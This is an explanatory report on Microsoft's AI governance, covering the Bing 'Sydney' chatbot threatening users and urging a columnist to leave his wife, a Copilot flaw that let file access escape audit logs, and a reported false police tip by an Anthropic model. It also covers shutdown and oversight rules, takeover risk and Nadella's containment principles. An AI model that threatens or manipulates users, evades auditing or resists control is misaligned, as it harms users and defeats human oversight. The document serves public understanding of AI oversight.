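Microsoft opened a new Bing chatbot to testers on 7 February 2023, a month before it eliminated the team. The chatbot, code-named Sydney internally, ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Within days it was insulting and threatening users. In a conversation of about two hours, it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft found that long conversations could confuse the model, and on 17 February it limited users to five exchanges per conversation.

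Nadella said that month that AI can be perfected only in the market, much as Lee had argued after Tay. That is a weak excuse for this failure. Microsoft didn't need millions of people to find out how a chatbot behaves in a long conversation, and the remedy was a simple limit that it could have set before the launch. A user of an early version had even complained on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022 that the chatbot was misbehaving.

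Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve new models before release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model, then confirmed that some had included results from an early version of it. The company also confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though it approved them later.

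In 2016 Nadella had asked whether a company should launch a learning system somewhere smaller first and watch. Trying Bing out in one country could have been a sensible way to do that, but a trial only helps if somebody acts on what they see. Microsoft went ahead with a public preview, and the chatbot behaved badly again. The board's rule also failed before the model reached the public, which was the only point where it mattered. The Standard had been in force for years by then, so the lack of a procedure doesn't explain these failures.

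### The structure in 2026

Microsoft has since added more layers of oversight. The Responsible AI Council meets quarterly and includes corporate vice presidents from every part of the business. Below them, division leaders and "champions" in the product groups apply the rules. A board committee also receives regular reports. Scott, one of the two men whose pressure Montgomery described, co-leads the council. This may help, because warnings reach someone who can act on them, but it doesn't make the reviewers independent of the people who want to ship.

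Microsoft rebuilt the Standard in the year to mid-2026, with help from more than 80 employees across over 30 teams. One chapter now covers AI that Microsoft develops, and a new one covers AI that it buys from others and deploys. Some requirements apply to every system, and others only to particular scenarios, such as agents. Under a new policy on sensitive interactions, which Sydney would have violated, teams must prevent chatbots from behaving too much like people and help users avoid emotional entanglement with them.

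Outsiders still find problems that Microsoft's review process misses. Researchers discovered that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the audit log, which customers rely on to see who did what. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries in a second set of logs, reported no evidence that anyone had been harmed, and then fixed the fault. Without the second set, it would have had a much harder time finding out what Copilot had done, which it would need to know before undoing any harm.

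### The Humanist AI Code of Conduct

Until recently Microsoft depended on OpenAI for its most powerful models. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own and capped the size of the models it could train. After those limits ended, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the Microsoft AI division, announced a team in November 2025 to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence", very advanced AI that stays in the service of people. Because Microsoft now trains its own frontier models, it has to decide how they should behave, and on 14 September 2026 the division published a draft code for this, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*.

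The draft took five or six months to write, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). In an interview in that article, Suleyman compared the draft to a constitution. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It applies to the division's own MAI models and starts from the premise that people matter more than AI.

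Most of the rules are about control. A model must never resist a person who interrupts, corrects or shuts it down, and must not hide its actions from human auditors. A model working on its own needs an agreed stopping point and can't continue past it without new permission. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, singles out the rule that text in a file, web page or message from another AI system carries no authority by default. This rule is meant to stop the kind of hidden instruction that Cowork's reviewers worried about.

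The model must also not expand its task or adopt goals that nobody gave it, according to Huxiu's *微软开始强调“人类控制权”* (2026). It should not imitate consciousness, flatter users or make them emotionally dependent. If a user plainly needs human support, the model should help them find it. Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026) lists outright bans, including on helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and carrying out offensive cyber operations.

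Under the Standard, employees must assess a product, document the results and submit the product for review before release. If they skip a step, a manager can notice and hold somebody responsible. The Code, by contrast, describes how a model should behave while it is working, perhaps with nobody watching. Microsoft can't discipline a model for ignoring a rule, so it has to train the model to follow the rule and then test whether the training worked.

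This brings Microsoft closer to Asimov, whose laws bound the robot, than Nadella was in 2016. The Code also sets an order of priority, which Nadella's list lacked: the Code itself, then the policies of the business that deploys the model, then the wishes of the user. A model must fail at its task if success would "meaningfully" violate the Code. But in the middle of a task, the model has to judge what counts as meaningful, and it could be so cautious that it abandons useful work or so lax that the rule has no effect.

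So far the Code hasn't changed any model. Microsoft opened it to public comment for six weeks, plans a revised version for the end of 2026, and intends to use that version to guide development from 2027. It calls the document a north star, not a guarantee of how its models perform today. MAI models will have to satisfy both the Code and the company's safety and legal reviews.

The Code also leaves a large gap. Hennis points out that another company's model doesn't fall under the Code just because Microsoft uses or hosts it. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, includes an MAI model, and the Code would apply to that model but not to the product as a whole. If the Code had been in force in February 2023, it would not have applied to Sydney, which ran on an OpenAI model.

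## Nadella on regulation and risk, and the White House commitments

Microsoft can change the AI rules it wrote for itself, but since 2018 it has also asked governments for rules that would bind both it and its competitors, starting with facial recognition. In July 2018, Brad Smith called on the US Congress to regulate the technology. That December, he proposed a law requiring independent tests for accuracy and bias, human review of serious decisions, and normally a court order before police could track a particular person in public.

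Nadella gave the commercial reason for regulation at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019. He said the market did not distinguish good uses of facial recognition from bad ones, and he welcomed regulation that would prevent a race to the bottom. He had a point, because when Microsoft turned down the California police force, a competitor was free to make the sale.

Washington State, where Microsoft has its headquarters, passed a facial-recognition law in March 2020 with the company's support. The American Civil Liberties Union opposed it and wanted a moratorium instead. In June 2020, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until Congress passed a national law. It was not selling to them at the time, so the promise affected only future sales.

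Also in 2020, Nadella compared the regulation AI needed to food-safety rules. Food inspectors can enter a factory, and regulators can take a product off the shelves without its maker's consent. If Nadella wanted regulators to have similar powers over AI, he was asking for much more than the public debate he had proposed in 2016.

### From "runaway" AI to licensing

In February 2023, as Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot, Nadella told CBS News that "runaway" AI would be a real problem and that the solution was to make sure it never ran away. He thought people should first use powerful models where humans were unquestionably in charge. Bing seemed to meet that standard because a person reads each answer and decides what to do with it. But it soon began threatening users, which a chatbot can do even while humans remain in control.

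On 4 May 2023, Nadella went to the White House with the heads of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Vice President Kamala Harris told them they had an ethical, moral and legal responsibility to make their products safe.

Three weeks later, Smith published Microsoft's proposals for AI law. He wanted a new US agency to license the most capable models and the data centres that run them, and a legal requirement for "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid. A licensing agency could block a release, which no one outside Microsoft had the power to do at the time. Critics objected that licences would favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers and paperwork.

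### The commitments of July 2023

Seven companies made the White House voluntary commitments on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Smith represented Microsoft, and Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI, represented Inflection, his start-up at the time. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The companies made eight promises:

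1. Test models for dangerous abilities and other risks by red teaming, using both staff and outsiders.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks.
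6. Report publicly on what models can do, their limitations and their safety tests.
7. Research risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with major problems, such as climate change and cancer.

Beyond the White House commitments, Microsoft promised to support a licensing regime for highly capable models and a national registry of high-risk systems, and to publish a yearly report on its responsible AI work. It has kept its promise to publish the report. Licensing needed an act of Congress, so Microsoft could only promise to argue for it.

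No one could enforce the White House commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the commitments carried no penalties and that the White House created no way to monitor them. Much of the wording was also vague. For instance, a company that promises to "empower" its safety teams can claim success after almost any change.

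The July commitments were also narrower than they seemed, because they applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. They therefore excluded Bing's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and had the most public failures of any Microsoft product that year.

### How Microsoft scored

Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that, by the end of 2024, it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored each of the 480 cases separately and agreed on about 76 percent of them. The whole group settled the others by discussion.

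The average score was 53 percent. Microsoft came fourth with 73.3 percent, or 22 of the 30 points, behind OpenAI (83.3), Anthropic (80) and Google (76.7). Apple came last with 13.3 percent.

The paper identifies five of the eight points that Microsoft missed, because very few companies earned them. The researchers found no adequate public evidence that Microsoft:

- had a programme to detect insider threats to its model weights
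- shared non-public information about risks with the government
- had red-teamed for every kind of risk the commitments listed
- gave its trust and safety teams enough resources or authority
- supported projects to help citizens understand AI.

No company earned the last of these points. Microsoft's missing point for trust and safety teams is more significant because the company had eliminated its Ethics and Society team in 2023, although the researchers did not cite that decision.

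Microsoft did relatively well on protecting model weights, where it tied for first place by meeting two of three indicators. Eleven companies met none.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company could keep a promise privately and get no credit, or get credit for publishing a good policy that it ignored. The researchers also gave points for helpful steps even when a company's other actions worked against them. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since Microsoft was already red-teaming models and writing safety documentation before it signed. The researchers recommended that companies report within six months on what they had done differently because of such promises.

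President Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but his administration did not undo the voluntary commitments, which had no legal force to remove. In September 2026 the White House reached a new AI accord with six companies. Microsoft was not one of them, according to *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026).

### Liability as a brake on deployment

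In February 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Nadella whether he expected superhuman intelligence during his time as chief executive. Nadella said the biggest limit on powerful AI would probably be the legal system, which is based on humans owning property, having rights and being liable for harm. He said even the most powerful AI would have to work with authority delegated by a human, and that nobody could deploy such a system today without "someone indemnifying it as a human".

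Some people fear an AI takeoff, in which systems improve so quickly that people lose control. Nadella said this might be a real problem, but that "the real problem will be in the courts" first, because no society would accept "AI did that" as an excuse.

This partly answers a question that his 2016 principle of algorithmic accountability left open. If an AI agent ruins a customer, the customer can pursue a person or a company. Liability also gives businesses a reason to test their products even before any AI law passes, because they will have to pay for foreseeable damage.

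But Nadella overstated how much harm liability prevents. Courts usually act after the harm is done, and companies release products without knowing how a court would divide the blame among the model's maker, the business that deployed it and the user. A victim who can't find out what the AI did may never get to court. Liability is weakest against the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

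Patel asked what would happen if one country had more permissive laws. Nadella replied that there would always be rogue states and criminals, but that the world already makes them face consequences. This is a fair answer for ordinary crime but less reassuring for an AI takeoff, where the consequences might come too late.

Nadella also accepted that the courts weren't enough. When asked about Sydney and future agents that might work for weeks, he said Microsoft would have to monitor systems while they ran and research alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. He wanted to limit what agents could do, for example by restricting where they could run the code they wrote. These ideas became the basis of his advice to companies in 2026.

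### A few models and everybody else

Nadella told Patel that a democracy could not stay stable if capital earned a return and labour did not. He extended the argument on 14 June 2026 in an essay on X, "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable". IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future* quotes his warning about companies "ceding value to a few models that eat everything they see". He argued that society would not let a few models take most of the value.

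The worry is that a model used by every law firm, for example, could absorb each firm's expertise, which the model's provider would then sell to all of them. A firm would be paying for a service that made its own expertise worthless.

In July, Nadella told Microsoft engineers that it made "no economic sense" for two companies to hold all the "token capital" while everybody else rented it, according to Quartz (2026). He also criticised AI leaders in an interview with The Wall Street Journal that year. Outlook Business' *Satya Nadella Has a Warning for AI's Biggest Players* summarises his complaint that a small group of companies was using dire predictions about security and jobs to justify limitless expansion, and that the public would not tolerate it.

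By November he was more alarmed. In a discussion after his keynote at Microsoft's Ignite conference, he said a model with no limits could become a health-care company or a bank, or even "take over the government". He doubted that anyone could win an election in an economy with capital but no labour, according to a Verge report reproduced in Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026).

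Nadella said that spreading the technology broadly is the most important social and technical issue, but his argument is more a prediction about politics than a proposal for law. A government that agreed with him could tighten competition law, tax the gains or restrict what model makers learn from their customers' data. Each would affect Microsoft differently, and he did not choose among them in these remarks.

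### Pacing and outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. In a post on 13 September, Nadella backed deliberate pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He also backed embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside an AI company with nearly the same access as its staff.

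Such evaluators would fill a gap in Microsoft's procedures, where executives responsible for shipping products also have the final say on safety. An embedded evaluator in 2022 might have noticed that Microsoft was testing GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval. But unless a law or contract lets evaluators delay a release, they depend on the company to act on what they find.

Pacing is even harder to leave to individual companies, because one that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors. Pacing would probably hurt Microsoft less than the leaders, because it has only recently begun training its own frontier models and could use the time to catch up.

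In October, Nadella told the podcast 20VC that he had been wrong to think alignment would come with scale. If larger models become safer by themselves, building them quickly is part of the solution, but if they don't, the case for slowing down is much stronger.

### Models as insider risks

Nadella's *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), published on 10 October, is addressed mainly to organisations that use AI. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently disclosed a series of incidents, including one in which an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a police homicide case.

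Nadella noted that engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular piece of code but can't do the same with a model. Yet companies give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. He concluded that these companies can't hand responsibility to the model's maker, whatever assurances the maker gives.

Nadella proposed that companies treat a model as they would a powerful employee. A bank limits what each trader can do and keeps records, even if it trusts its traders, because anyone can make a mistake or be compromised. He called this separating "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

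He listed seven principles. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers:

| Nadella's principle | What it asks of the company | For the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model diversity | Don't depend on one model or let it check its own work | A second model or a clerk checks the invoices |
| Observe everything | Keep tamper-proof records that people can read | Every payment leaves an entry the agent can't edit |
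| Verifiability | Keep testing the whole system, including failures and attacks | Testers submit forged invoices |
| Independent controls | Decide separately what the model can reach and do | The bank enforces a payment limit |
| Independent auditability | Keep validation independent of the model | Auditors use bank records, not the agent's summary |
| Containment | Assume the model is compromised and be able to stop it | A manager can halt a batch of payments halfway |
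| Incident disclosure | Tell those affected and share the lessons | The company informs suppliers and warns other users |

The "emergency brake" is part of containment. Nadella wrote that an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task.

These principles are more practical than the 2016 requirements because an auditor could check most of them, for example by confirming that a company has a payment limit outside the agent. They also don't require anyone to solve alignment first. Nadella set that problem aside and asked how to limit the damage if a model fails.

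People can shut an AI system off too late, as happened with Tay. An agent that pays a thousand invoices a minute could empty an account before a manager switched it off, so the automatic payment limit probably matters more than the off switch. Records can also be incomplete, as they were when Microsoft's Copilot could open files without leaving an entry in the audit log.

Nadella called it "non-negotiable" that model makers let customers see a model's reasoning. He added that this was not enough, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's account of itself reliably accurate. Microsoft might be able to negotiate this access with a large AI company, but a small business can't.

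### Who benefits from these rules

Microsoft has a commercial interest here. Its cloud computing and office software let customers use models from several companies. If businesses avoid depending on one model and buy separate software to control and record what models do, Microsoft can sell them that software. The Miami Herald made this objection to the June argument, writing that Microsoft's preferred outcome was a platform that wins "regardless of which model runs on it". It added that Nadella was partly protecting against political risk to an AI business with $37 billion in annual revenue.

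Nadella's argument can still be sound even though he stands to gain from it. Keeping controls outside the system they control is an old rule in computer security, which he dates to the 1970s, and a hospital would be wise to follow it whoever sold the software. His interests are also mixed, because Microsoft earns money from Anthropic, one of the companies whose dominance he warns about. Microsoft agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, which pledged to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, and Copilot Cowork is built around Anthropic's technology.

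Nadella's commercial interest shows more in what he leaves out. He wrote that no single model should control both a system's behaviour and the evidence about it, but he doesn't extend this reasoning to suppliers, where it also applies. A customer who gets the model, the software that runs it and the audit logs from Microsoft depends on one company to report its own failures. A few cloud platforms could take most of the value from AI as easily as a few models could. A customer who applied his principles consistently would buy some of the controls from another company.

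### What Nadella leaves to companies

Smith has made Microsoft's most specific requests for legislation, asking for limits on facial recognition in 2018 and for licensing in 2023. In October 2026 he called for global rules on AI. Nadella has supported regulation in general terms and has argued that existing liability already restrains companies. But in his October article, he asks for industry standards where current ones are insufficient and doesn't propose a law requiring any of the seven principles. He writes that "we need" incident disclosure, which companies have good reason to avoid, but names no regulator to receive the reports.

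Nadella returned to pacing on 6 December in a LinkedIn essay, "The Two Frontiers of Intelligence". He called pacing "the right debate to have", especially as AI moves into cybersecurity, cryptography and biology. He also welcomed the White House accord that Microsoft had not signed, and coordination with the government's task force, the SI Force. As Constantin notes, most of the essay is about cost, with Nadella arguing that today's models are already capable enough for much office work and that companies should ask how much intelligence a task is worth. A business that followed this advice would often choose a smaller, cheaper model, so it would have less need for the most powerful systems, even without a law on pacing.
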